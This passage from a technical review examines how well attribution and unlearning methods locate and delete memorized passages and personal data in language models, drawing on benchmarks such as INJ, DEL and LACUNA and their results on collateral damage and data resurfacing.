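| Activations | 1 | 1 |
| IG, both neurons in one layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG, neurons in different layers | 0 | 0 |
| Hard Concrete | near 1 | near 0 |

Zero-Out misses both neurons because ablating either one leaves $r$ at 1. IG finds both if they are in the same layer, because it scales them up together and recall grows until they reach half strength. If they are in different layers, IG scales up one while the other is fully on, so recall never changes and both get a score of zero.

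When either of two neurons, A and B, can produce full recall alone, Hard Concrete keeps only one, since keeping both would double the penalty and improve nothing. Either neuron could end up with the score near 1, leaving the other near 0. If an experimenter ablates the high-scoring neuron, the other still produces full recall. Ablating more neurons catches the second one only by luck, because its score may be no higher than an unrelated neuron's. Slimming is less predictable here. Two masks of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one mask of 1, so the fractional values that Hard Concrete removes might have revealed both neurons.

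In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the same OR gate in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. A mask-learning method that also uses the hard concrete distribution found only one of the heads, and the mask's starting values determined which. A method that used gradients to estimate the effect of removing each head on its own found neither.

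Learning a mask and deleting a passage test the selected neurons in opposite ways. A mask is learned by switching off every neuron outside the selected set and checking that recall survives, which finds a set sufficient for recall. Deletion switches off the selected set and leaves everything else on, and recall must then fail, so the set has to be necessary for recall. Hard Concrete fixes the mismatch between fractional masks and ablation, but not the one between sufficient and necessary sets.

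A sufficient set can also be larger than deletion requires. Suppose recall needs both neuron C and neuron D, and D also helps with another memorized passage. The mask has to keep both, although ablating C alone would stop the recall. Ablating D as well would damage the second passage unnecessarily. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest sufficient set contains every component of each AND gate but only one from each OR gate, and the reverse holds for the smallest set whose removal stops the behavior. Both sets contain all the components whose effects add up.

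One remedy is to run the test in both directions. If the experimenter silences both A and B and then restores one at a time, each brings recall back, so this test finds both. Chen and colleagues combined this test with the usual one in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. On three simple tasks, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence, removing the connections this combination found did more damage than removing the same number found by the usual test alone. These connections were between larger components, and the tasks did not involve memorized passages. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), however, applies both tests to memorized text, checking whether the selected components can block recall and whether they can induce it. Another option is to train the mask for deletion from the start, as BalancedSubnet does with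 individual weights.

Redundancy can explain only part of the imperfect erasure that Chang and colleagues found. When they ablated the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete, 0.5% of each layer, Pythia-6.9B got 57.7% of the target tokens wrong on average, so recall of many tokens depended on those neurons. If every passage had a complete backup, the ablation would have changed nothing. The other tokens may have survived because of backups, or also because the passage depended on more neurons than the quota allowed, each making a small contribution.

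Some recall may not depend on feed-forward neurons. Dentan and colleagues cite experiments in which switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall while preserving performance. All five methods would miss anything stored in those blocks.

Running Zero-Out before and after ablating the selected neurons can distinguish backups from ordinary spreading. A backup neuron would score near zero in the intact model and high after the ablation, whereas a neuron that makes a small independent contribution would matter both times. Chang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the share of failures caused by redundancy is unknown.

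### Choosing the token before the neuron

The memorization loss weights every token in the suffix equally, but Huang and colleagues found that a model can predict some of these tokens without having memorized the passage. A method that looks for the neurons responsible for predicting all the tokens will therefore find some that only do ordinary prediction. Two methods from 2026 choose positions in the text before they choose what to change in the model.

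Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question. For each token they calculate

$$\omega_t=\log\frac{P(x_t)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t)},$$

where $P(x_t)$ and $P_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to the token $x_t$ after the text before it. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models might give "is" a probability of 0.9, so $\omega_t$ is 0. If the model gives the first digits a probability of 0.98 and the reference gives them 0.1, $\omega_t$ is about 2.3. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal.

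The comparison detects exposure to the text. Zhang and colleagues used scores from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to predict which tokens a 6.9-billion-parameter model had learned from particular text in its training data. The scores had an AUC of 0.95, while the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than chance. The method resembles Feldman's comparison of models trained with and without an example, applied to single tokens. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that a high score can also come from legitimate learning.

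They then look for directions in one layer's activations instead of neurons. Let $h_t$ be the activations at a position with a positive signal, and $g_t$ the gradient that shows how changing them would affect the likelihood of the text. The method seeks a detecting direction $u$ and a correcting direction $v$ that maximize

$$\sum_t (u^\top h_t)(g_t^\top v),$$

while fixing the average squared response of $u$ at the remaining positions. That condition supplies some of what the five earlier scores lack, since it counts against directions that respond just as strongly to ordinary text. When the model generates text, the method subtracts a multiple of $v$ wherever the response to $u$ passes a threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues calculate the directions from a set of training sequences, so the correction isn't specific to one passage. It also leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who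 has the weights can run the model without it.

Hakimi and colleagues do edit the weights, and they select neurons for a single continuation as follows.

1. Choose a token in the continuation, ignoring punctuation and very common words.
2. For each layer, divide the amount by which the feed-forward output raises the score of that token by the largest amount by which it raises any token's score. Keep up to five layers with the highest ratios above 0.2.
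3. In each of those layers, take the five neurons whose terms $h_iv_i$ are closest to the vector that the layer passes on.
4. Discard any neuron for which the chosen token is not among the 50 tokens that its output vector raises most or the 50 that it lowers most.

This gives at most 25 neurons for one token. The method changes their output vectors $v_i$, rather than ablating them, to make the neurons push against the token while changing the scores of other tokens as little as possible. The target is a push against the token 20 times as strong as the neuron's original push toward it. The edit achieves a fraction $c$ of the intended change, which varies by token, so a helpful contribution is multiplied by $1-21c$. If $c$ is 0.2, a contribution of 1 becomes −3.2, but if $c$ is 0.02, it only falls to 0.58.

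Hakimi and colleagues choose tokens by how much suppression they expect per unit of weight change, and they choose again after each round of edits. With up to five edits per continuation, 24% of 634 continuations in OLMo-7B were still recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts. That figure was 64% when they edited only at the first eligible token. Choosing the rarest token worked even worse than choosing the first.

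Five edits are far fewer than the 2,500 ablations in Pythia-6.9B, but this doesn't mean that five neurons stored the text, because an edited neuron can block a token by pushing strongly against it even if it originally contributed very little to the recall. Ablation can only remove what a neuron already contributes, so Chang and colleagues consider it a better test of localization. The choice of neurons did matter, since editing random ones worked much less well. But the choice of token favors places that are easy to edit, which may not be where the model stores the passage. The edits also damaged about 19% of the model's previously correct predictions in other contexts that called for the same tokens. An earlier editing method, REVS, damaged 4% but left 32% of the continuations recoverable.

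All these methods select neurons based on the model's state at the time of the search, so further training can make the selection outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located 800 components that Mistral-7B used for arithmetic and fine-tuned only those. This worked no better than fine-tuning 800 random components, because fine-tuning changed which components the task relied on. Components located after a trial round of fine-tuning did better. Feed-forward components changed less than attention components, so neurons selected for memorized text may stay relevant for longer, but the experiments covered whole tasks, not single passages.

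## Whether the methods find the weights that store the item

An attribution method ranks the neurons for any passage, but the ranking may be wrong. Checking it requires knowing where the model stores the passage, which nobody knows for an ordinarily trained model. Comparing two methods doesn't help much. Activations and Integrated Gradients might choose the same 80 neurons in a layer because those neurons store the passage, or only because both formulas multiply by the neuron's activation. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons circular in *LACUNA*, because they measure only agreement with a reference method that may be wrong.

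Ablation is a more independent check, but backup neurons can keep recall intact after a neuron that stores the passage is removed. Removing a neuron that only helps process the prompt can also make recall fail. Some researchers have therefore trained new information into weights they chose in advance, so they know which weights a method should find.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang and colleagues did this in their INJ benchmark. They used language models trained on data from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became widely known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.

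1. Take a fresh copy of the model and choose 1% or 0.1% of the neurons' output vectors $v_i$ at random from all the feed-forward layers.
2. Freeze all the other weights and train the chosen vectors on one sentence until the loss is below 0.05, which means a typical probability of at least 95% for each right token.
3. Run an attribution method on this model and take the top $k$% of neurons in each layer.
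4. Count the share of the altered neurons that the method found.

The table gives the average share found in Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | 1% altered, 1% chosen | 1% altered, 5% chosen | 0.1% altered, 0.1% chosen | 0.1% altered, 0.5% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 76.4% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 66.5% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.8% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
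| Activations | 7.9% | 27.3% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random choice | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, so the scores do contain information about where the sentence is stored. But most of the neurons the methods chose had not been altered. When 1% of the model's neurons (about 5,200) were altered and Hard Concrete chose 5% (about 26,200), it found about 4,000 of the altered ones. When 0.1% were altered and 0.5% chosen, about 430 of the 2,600 chosen neurons were correct, so in both cases about five out of six were wrong.

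The results also varied between models. When 1% of the neurons were altered and the method chose 5%, Hard Concrete found 87.4% of the altered neurons in the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but only 48.1% in GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. Zero-Out found only 13.7% in GPT2-XL and was too slow to run on Pythia-6.9B.

These figures count all the altered neurons equally, though some probably matter more than others. In plain gradient descent, the change to $v_i$ is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a neuron that is almost inactive throughout the sentence hardly changes. The benchmark still counts it as one of the neurons to find, so a method that rightly leaves it out gets a lower score.

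Conversely, some of the 22,200 neurons that count as errors may be necessary for recall, because recall also relies on general abilities that the model had before it learned the sentence, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark tests whether a method can find where training put the new information, not which neurons recall depends on. For deletion, this is the more useful test, since ablating neurons that support general abilities such as grammar would damage other text.

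### Whether planted storage resembles natural storage

The model learns a sentence planted this way by training on it alone, and only a randomly chosen set of vectors can change. In ordinary training, a passage appears among billions of other tokens, any weight can change, and later text can partly overwrite what the model learned from the passage. If Ghosal and colleagues are right, ordinary training also tends to store a passage partly in features that other text uses, whereas the planting method picks vectors at random, regardless of which features already exist.

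Planted sentences may be easier to find because, when only a few vectors can change, each may have to change a lot, which could make its neuron stand out. The methods did better with 0.1% of the vectors altered than with 1%, and Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that this is because the information is more concentrated.

The benchmark ranks the methods much as ablation does on passages that models memorized in ordinary training, which is the main evidence that it is relevant to natural memorization. The two methods that learn a mask, Hard Concrete and Slimming, ranked highest in both tests. On planted items, Hard Concrete beat Integrated Gradients by a statistically significant margin in 23 of 24 comparisons, and Slimming did so in all 24. The order of the other methods is less stable. Activations usually came last, but it beat Integrated Gradients in Pythia-6.9B when only 0.1% of the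 vectors were altered.

However, a method's rank doesn't measure its accuracy on natural passages. Hard Concrete could rank first in both tests even if it found 76% of the neurons that store a planted sentence and 10% of those that store a natural one.

### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues wanted to plant data in a way that was closer to real training. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in 1.4 billion tokens about 1,200 invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. They focused on four kinds of information: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers.

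The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap. They masked gradients so that text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. They excluded a few parts of the model, including the last two layers, which they later trained to answer questions. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept, so the weights to find made up 15% of the eligible total.

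Five percent was the smallest share that worked. With 1% or 2%, neither model memorized the data well enough to be useful. One percent of the smaller model is around ten million weights, which should be more than enough to store the data on about 200 people. The difficulty was probably in training so few scattered weights while ordinary text kept changing them. This is another sign that the INJ benchmark, where nothing else was changing, made storage in a small set of neurons unusually easy.

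For each kind of information, Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 people to forget and 100 to keep, choosing only people whose data the model could reproduce. They then tested three existing unlearning methods.

- SimNPO trains the whole model to give the unwanted answers lower probability, and pushes less hard as the probability falls.
- AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of certain feed-forward layers, in a way designed to leave the model's responses to other facts unchanged.
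- MemFlex uses gradients to choose the modules in which the data to forget and the data to keep pull in different directions, and changes only those.

They compared these with an oracle called OracleGrad, which is given the true mask and can change only the weights inside it. Its training objective is to raise the loss on the data to forget and lower it on the data to keep.

Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each method targeted the weights in the forget mask. They scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far unlearning had reversed the change made when the data was added. The AUC is the probability that a random weight inside the mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 again means no better than chance. They tried several scores for each method and reported the highest AUC.

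The next table gives the results for email addresses, with the 1-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second. The answer columns give the percentage of tokens the model still got right. The change in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is in percentage points.

| Method | Answers to forget | Answers to keep | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
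| MemFlex | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

The AUC hardly changed with the kind of information. SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers and kept all the others with an AUC barely above chance, so a method can do well on these tests without finding the weights that store the item. It severely damaged the larger model's general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points depending on the information removed. The oracle avoided this damage but didn't always forget the most. On phone numbers, it left 6.3% of the tokens in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% for SimNPO.

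### A missed target or an impossible one

An edit can have an AUC near 0.5 even if every weight it changes is inside the mask. Suppose it changes 1% of the masked weights and no others. The remaining 99% tie with the weights outside the mask, so on a simple measure of change the AUC is only 0.505. The AUC thus depends on how many of the masked weights an edit changes, as well as on whether it changes weights outside the mask. The oracle's 0.915 is what it would get by changing 83% of the masked weights and no others. This matters most for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which leave much of the model unchanged, so Boglioni and colleagues also calculated the AUC within the components that these two methods edit. It was no better.

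The edits didn't favor the weights that stored the data, but this doesn't show that no method could have found those weights. SimNPO has no step for locating them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose among whole layers or modules, but the masked weights were scattered at random, so every large module had about the same share of them and no choice of modules could have been much better than another. For AlphaEdit, Boglioni and colleagues also used the early-to-middle layers that earlier work had recommended, without running a localization step. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 was close to inevitable. If a model stores natural passages mainly in certain layers, as some evidence suggests, choosing the right layers could be more useful than it was here.

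This comparison included none of the five methods from the INJ benchmark. Those methods would also have had trouble, because they select whole neurons, and only about 15% of each neuron's thousands of weights would be in the forget mask. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and found that the models memorized about equally well. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Repeating the comparison with whole-neuron masks would be a fairer test of methods such as Hard Concrete.

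Some evidence suggests that the scattered weights are hard to recognize. A classifier trained to detect differences in the weights caused by the masked training had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing. But a classifier that looks only at the weights has less information than a method that runs the model on the data to forget. No one has tested whether such a method could recover a scattered mask.

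### Whether an edit has to reach the storing weights

Even a method that found the right weights might not produce better edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid", so that the model no longer completes "which is located in" correctly. It then restores the original activations at one position and a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability of "Spain" comes back.

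They also edited the model to give a false answer, such as "Sweden", using ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers where restoring the activations has a large effect. Across 652 facts, the correlation between this effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

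ROME left little variation in success to explain, because its average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues edited except the last. But they repeated the comparison with other editing methods and goals, including erasing the true answer instead of inserting a false one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

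They suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override information that the model added in another. They also point out that tracing finds where the activations carry a fact, which need not be where the weights store it. The result therefore counts against using causal tracing to choose a layer for editing, but it doesn't show that storage has no location.

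*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more optimistic about localization. It distinguishes the stage at which a model looks up a fact from the later stage at which it extracts the answer. It proposes editing at the lookup stage, because a fact that remains in the activations might be extracted another way. On this view, tracing fails as a guide because it identifies the wrong stage.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled which weights stored the data, so they did not have to rely on tracing to find them. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and set aside a tenth of it to be forgotten. They first trained a model on the other nine tenths, changing all its weights. Then they trained it on the remaining tenth, changing only a random 10% of the feed-forward output vectors. Finally, they unlearned that tenth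 either by changing only the vectors that stored it or by changing only a different random 10% of the vectors.

Targeting the true location was not detectably better than targeting a random one. Lee and colleagues compared the two with four unlearning methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B) and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and keeping. The true location did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons and the random one in 7, and no difference was statistically significant. Five runs for each would probably have been enough to detect a large advantage, but not necessarily a small one.

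They also tested three existing methods for choosing vectors in models trained normally on all of TOFU. Unlearning worked better with a random 10% of the vectors than with the 10% chosen by any of these methods. One of the methods, Activations, usually came last in the INJ benchmark. They did not test Hard Concrete or Slimming, so the failure may not extend to the best methods.

Unlearning can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it. Suppose neuron A stores the answer to a question and adds 1 to that answer's score, and neuron B, which has nothing to do with the answer, is also active on that question. If training is allowed to change only B, it can make B subtract 1. The model's output is then the same as if it had never learned the answer, although A still adds 1.

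Lee and colleagues found fairly direct evidence for this kind of cancellation. In another experiment, they trained the vectors to make each feed-forward layer's output match what it was before the model learned the data. Changing the random 10% of the vectors achieved this about as well as changing the 10% that stored the data.

They conclude that there may be no uniquely responsible set of weights. But in their experiment there was one, because training on the data to be forgotten had changed only the chosen vectors. Unlearning through other vectors left all of those changes in the model. The experiment shows that many sets of weights can suppress an answer, including sets that don't store it. They acknowledge that the case is artificial. The 10% of vectors they allowed is also generous, and cancellation might be harder with 0.1%.

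### Whether the data come back

The location of an edit could still matter later. If the edit makes neuron B cancel neuron A's contribution, the answer can return when a rephrased question activates A but not B, or when further training changes B. Removing A's contribution would prevent this. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention right after unlearning, so their comparison doesn't test whether the answer returns later.

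Boglioni and colleagues did test it, but only for further training. After unlearning, they tuned each model to answer questions about other invented people whose data it had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the keep set. They then prompted the model 200 times about each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted the people whose data it revealed at least once.

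The attack recovered many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle, as one would expect if the first three methods had partly hidden the data and the oracle had erased it. But for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, even though its AUC was about 0.515, against 0.91 for the oracle. In the larger model, the attack recovered no phone numbers after MemFlex, whose AUC was 0.500. A method therefore didn't need to locate the right weights to withstand the attack. The attack also generally recovered much less from the larger model than from the smaller one, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model had forgotten more or the attack was too simple.

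The data that did come back after SimNPO and after the oracle belonged largely to the same people. For driver's licenses, the people were exactly the same. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some people's data may be harder to remove, whichever weights a method changes, although the numbers are small.

Even the result for email addresses doesn't isolate the effect of location. The oracle differs from SimNPO in its training objective as well as in the weights it may change. The data to keep also went into separate weights, so the oracle can target the unwanted data without changing those weights, an advantage no real method would have. A fairer control would use the oracle's objective with a random mask of the same size. Lee and colleagues made that comparison but didn't test whether the data came back. Running the resurfacing test on both masks would show whether the choice of weights matters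 for lasting deletion.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, offer some evidence from models without planted data. They looked for feed-forward vectors that encode a concept by checking which words each vector makes more likely. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. They used an attribution method to choose the vectors, but the effect of ablating them is a separate check on that choice. However, a concept appears in many training texts, so a vector that encodes one is probably much easier to find than the weights specific to a single passage.

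## Whether deleting one item spares the others

An ablation that removes its target is of little use for deletion if it also removes many other memorized passages. One can test for this without knowing where the model stores anything, by ablating the neurons chosen for one passage and checking which others the model can still reproduce. Chang and colleagues did this in their DEL benchmark, which uses passages that models memorized in ordinary training instead of planted sentences.

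For each of two Pythia models, they screened 102,400 sequences from the training data, using 32 tokens as the prefix and the next 48 as the suffix. They kept a passage if it met three conditions:

- The model got at least 90% of the suffix tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens.
- When the model wrote the suffix unaided, the result was within 20 single-character changes of the original.
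- The suffix had at least 16 distinct tokens, which excludes very repetitive text.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers used 505 passages for each model except GPT2-XL. They had no access to GPT2-XL's training data, so they collected 105 passages for it, largely by hand. These included poems, Bible verses, software licenses, mailing addresses and lists such as the signs of the zodiac.

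The researchers targeted each memorized passage in turn, except the five they had used for tuning. For each target, they ranked neurons with one of the five attribution methods and ablated the top 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the lowest. They then measured accuracy, the share of suffix tokens the model got right, on the target and on all the other memorized passages. They also measured perplexity on 2,048 sequences of ordinary text.

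### One target and 499 other passages

The table gives the average changes in Pythia-6.9B after ablating 0.5% of the neurons. Before ablation, accuracy was 99.7% and perplexity was 15.24.

| Method | Target (points) | Other memorized passages (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | +0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | +0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 |
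| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 |

Every method harmed the target at least three times as much as the average other passage, while deleting random neurons barely harmed either. The methods therefore do find neurons that matter more to the target than to other passages. The damage to the target was also substantial. If a model can predict about a quarter of these tokens without having trained on the passage, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, complete erasure would lower accuracy by about 75 points, and Hard Concrete lowered it by roughly three quarters of that amount.

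The damage to the other passages is small on average but large in total. Hard Concrete removed about 28 of the target's 48 tokens and an average of about 7 from each of the other 499 passages. That is some 3,500 tokens in total, or about 127 for each token removed from the target. Integrated Gradients removed about 16 tokens from the target and 1,170 from the others, or 76 for each target token. The true totals must be much higher, because these 499 passages are only a sample. Between 0.5% and 1% of the sequences that Chang and colleagues screened passed their filters, and the models were trained on many millions of sequences.

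Integrated Gradients erased much less than Hard Concrete, so its apparently greater specificity is better judged against Hard Concrete with only 0.1% of the neurons. That setting lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, about the same as Integrated Gradients with 0.5%. In the smaller Pythia model, however, Integrated Gradients was more specific. For a similar effect on the target, it lowered accuracy on the other passages by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

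Ablating more neurons also made the deletion less specific. When Chang and colleagues raised the share of ablated neurons from 0.1% to 0.5%, using Hard Concrete in Pythia-6.9B, the damage to the target doubled, but the damage to the other passages almost quadrupled. So the top-ranked neurons are the most specific to the target, but there are too few of them to erase it.

Perplexity on ordinary text would have revealed little of this damage. It rose by about 3%, which adds only 0.03 to the average loss per token. On the other memorized passages, the model had been getting nearly all the tokens right, presumably with near certainty. When it gets a token wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. If 14.7% of the tokens changed in this way, the average loss on those passages rose by at least 0.10, more than three times the increase on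 ordinary text. Neurons chosen for one memorized passage thus matter more to other memorized passages than to ordinary text, so checking only ordinary text will miss most of the collateral damage.

### One layer or many

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the ablation has to cover so many layers. In GPT2-XL, they used Integrated Gradients to select 0.1% of the neurons across 47 layers, or about 300 neurons. Ablating these lowered accuracy on the target by 25.8 points. Ablating 300 neurons from a single layer lowered it less in every layer except the lowest, where accuracy on the other passages also fell sharply. With Zero-Out and Activations, ablating even 1,500 neurons from one layer, almost a quarter of it, had less effect on the target than ablating 300 across all 47, again except at the bottom of the network.

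The researchers conclude that the model stores a passage across many layers, mostly in a few neurons in each. This agrees with what Maini and colleagues found for mislabeled images. The experiment is good evidence against storage in a single layer, but it doesn't show that every layer holds part of the passage. The set spread across layers contains only the six or so highest-scoring neurons from each, whereas the set of 300 from one layer must include many with much lower scores.

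### Passages that fail together

The deletions damaged some of the other passages more than others. Chang and colleagues examined this in GPT2-XL after sorting the passages into categories. Ablating the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one mailing address also caused large losses on other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another in the same way. One small set of neurons affected both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

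When deleting one item damages others, the method may be imprecise, choosing neurons that matter to addresses in general when a more specific set exists. Or the model may use the same neurons to recall several related passages, in which case no choice of neurons could delete one and spare the rest. Chang and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct, but they did find web pages that collect famous quotations from different poems and books, so GPT2-XL may have learned some of these passages from the same documents.

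All the methods examined produced similar patterns. This is mild evidence that passages share neurons, since methods with unrelated errors would confuse different passages. But the errors could easily be related, because every method scores neurons using only the target passage.

Whether this damage matters depends on the reason for the deletion. Someone deleting one person's address from a model that answers questions about businesses would want to keep the other addresses, while someone removing private contact details might welcome losing a few more. Chang and colleagues therefore say it is debatable whether damage to related passages should count against a method.

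### Protecting other text during the search

If the fault lies with the methods, the natural remedy is to tell the search what to spare. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, proposed a method of this kind called BalancedSubnet. It learns which individual weights to switch off by solving

$$\min_m\ \ w\,L_{\text{random}}(m)-(1-w)\,L_{\text{memorized}}(m),$$

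where $m$ is the mask, $L_{\text{memorized}}$ is the loss on the passages to delete, $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss on random unmemorized text, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Every weight has a score. At each step the method switches off a fixed fraction of the weights according to their scores, runs the model, and adjusts the scores so as to raise the first loss and lower the second. Unlike in Hard Concrete, a weight that ordinary text also needs is costly to remove.

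Sakarvadia and colleagues tested it on the Pythia passages from the DEL benchmark with a stricter criterion, counting a passage as memorized only if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 40 exactly. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B. Subnet is the same method without the term for random text, and Greedy adapts the search by Maini and colleagues to individual weights.

| Method | Passages recited exactly | Perplexity |
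|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.73 |
| Subnet | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 26.98 |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 20.14 |
| Greedy | 1.4% | 34.57 |

The protective term clearly works for the text it protects. Perplexity rose by 3.3 with it and by 10.0 without it, though the term also left slightly more passages intact. The effect was even clearer when Sakarvadia and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from a tiny model they had trained on number sequences. The backdoor was a trigger that made the model output one fixed token repeatedly. Subnet removed nearly all of this behavior but lowered accuracy on clean sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%, while BalancedSubnet removed all of it and left accuracy at 96.8%.

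In a small language model trained on Wikipedia, continuing to train on clean text removed every memorized noisy sequence and improved perplexity from 56.9 to 51.7. The ablation method BalancedSubnet also removed them all, leaving perplexity at 57.2. It took about a minute and a half, while the extra training took an hour. Example-tied dropout prevented memorization in these small models, but perplexity on ordinary text never fell below 500.

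These results don't answer the question that the DEL benchmark raised, because Sakarvadia and colleagues had each method remove all the memorized passages at once, which left none on which to measure collateral damage. The text that BalancedSubnet protects is also unmemorized, and Chang and colleagues' perplexity figures showed that an ablation can damage other memorized passages while doing little harm to ordinary text.

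The size of the edit is another reason for doubt. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the removal as precise, but in the Pythia models BalancedSubnet switched off roughly 2–10% of the weights, while most of the other methods that work on individual weights switched off less than 0.01%. In the larger model, that is between 140 and 690 million weights for 505 passages, or roughly 270,000 to 1.4 million per passage.

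Merullo and colleagues later measured the effect on unlisted passages, but they wanted to suppress all memorized text. They therefore counted it as a weakness of BalancedSubnet that the model still recited 60% of the historical quotations that were not on its list. For someone who wants to delete only the listed passages, the weakness is that the model no longer recited the other 40%. Exact recitation is a strict test, and some of those quotations may have changed by only a word or two. Still, protecting ordinary text during the search did not keep other memorized text intact.

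### Neurons for personal data

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) report a more favorable result for personal data in *DEPN*. They took BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on Enron emails that US regulators had made public, so that it memorized names and phone numbers in them. They then looked for "privacy neurons" in the model.

1. For each private text, score every feed-forward neuron with a form of Integrated Gradients.
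2. Let each text vote for the neurons with the highest scores.
3. Ablate the neurons with the most votes.

To delete 20 phone numbers that BERT had memorized from Enron emails, one study ablated 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the model's feed-forward neurons. It measured memorization by exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true number among all possible ones. An exposure of 10 means the number is in the top $1/2^{10}$, about one in a thousand. Average exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78, while perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

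That is a large reduction, from a typical rank of one in 55,000 to one in 900. But a model never trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, or about one in three, so much of the information remained. Ablating 200 random neurons also reduced exposure by about 3 points, more than half the reduction from ablating the chosen neurons, so a good part of the effect did not depend on finding the right neurons. Random neurons had almost no effect in the DEL benchmark, which suggests that recall in this BERT model was fragile. The results for names are hard to interpret because the reported scores, 1.21 before and 1.15 after, exceed the measure's defined maximum of 1.

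The method worked much less well when there was more to delete.

| Phone numbers to delete | Neurons ablated | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

With 1,000 phone numbers, the ablation barely improved privacy and did the most damage to general ability. This would be surprising if each phone number had a few neurons of its own. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the number of neurons per phone number also fell from ten to two. The larger sets also included phone numbers that the model had memorized less well before the ablation.

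The voting step makes the result even less relevant to deleting a single item. A neuron gets one vote for each of the twenty phone numbers it matters to, so the method tends to select neurons that the private texts share, which might be neurons for phone numbers in general. Wu and colleagues checked for side effects only by measuring perplexity on other emails. They did not report what happened to memorized phone numbers outside the set they were deleting, where damage is most likely, judging by the addresses in GPT2-XL.

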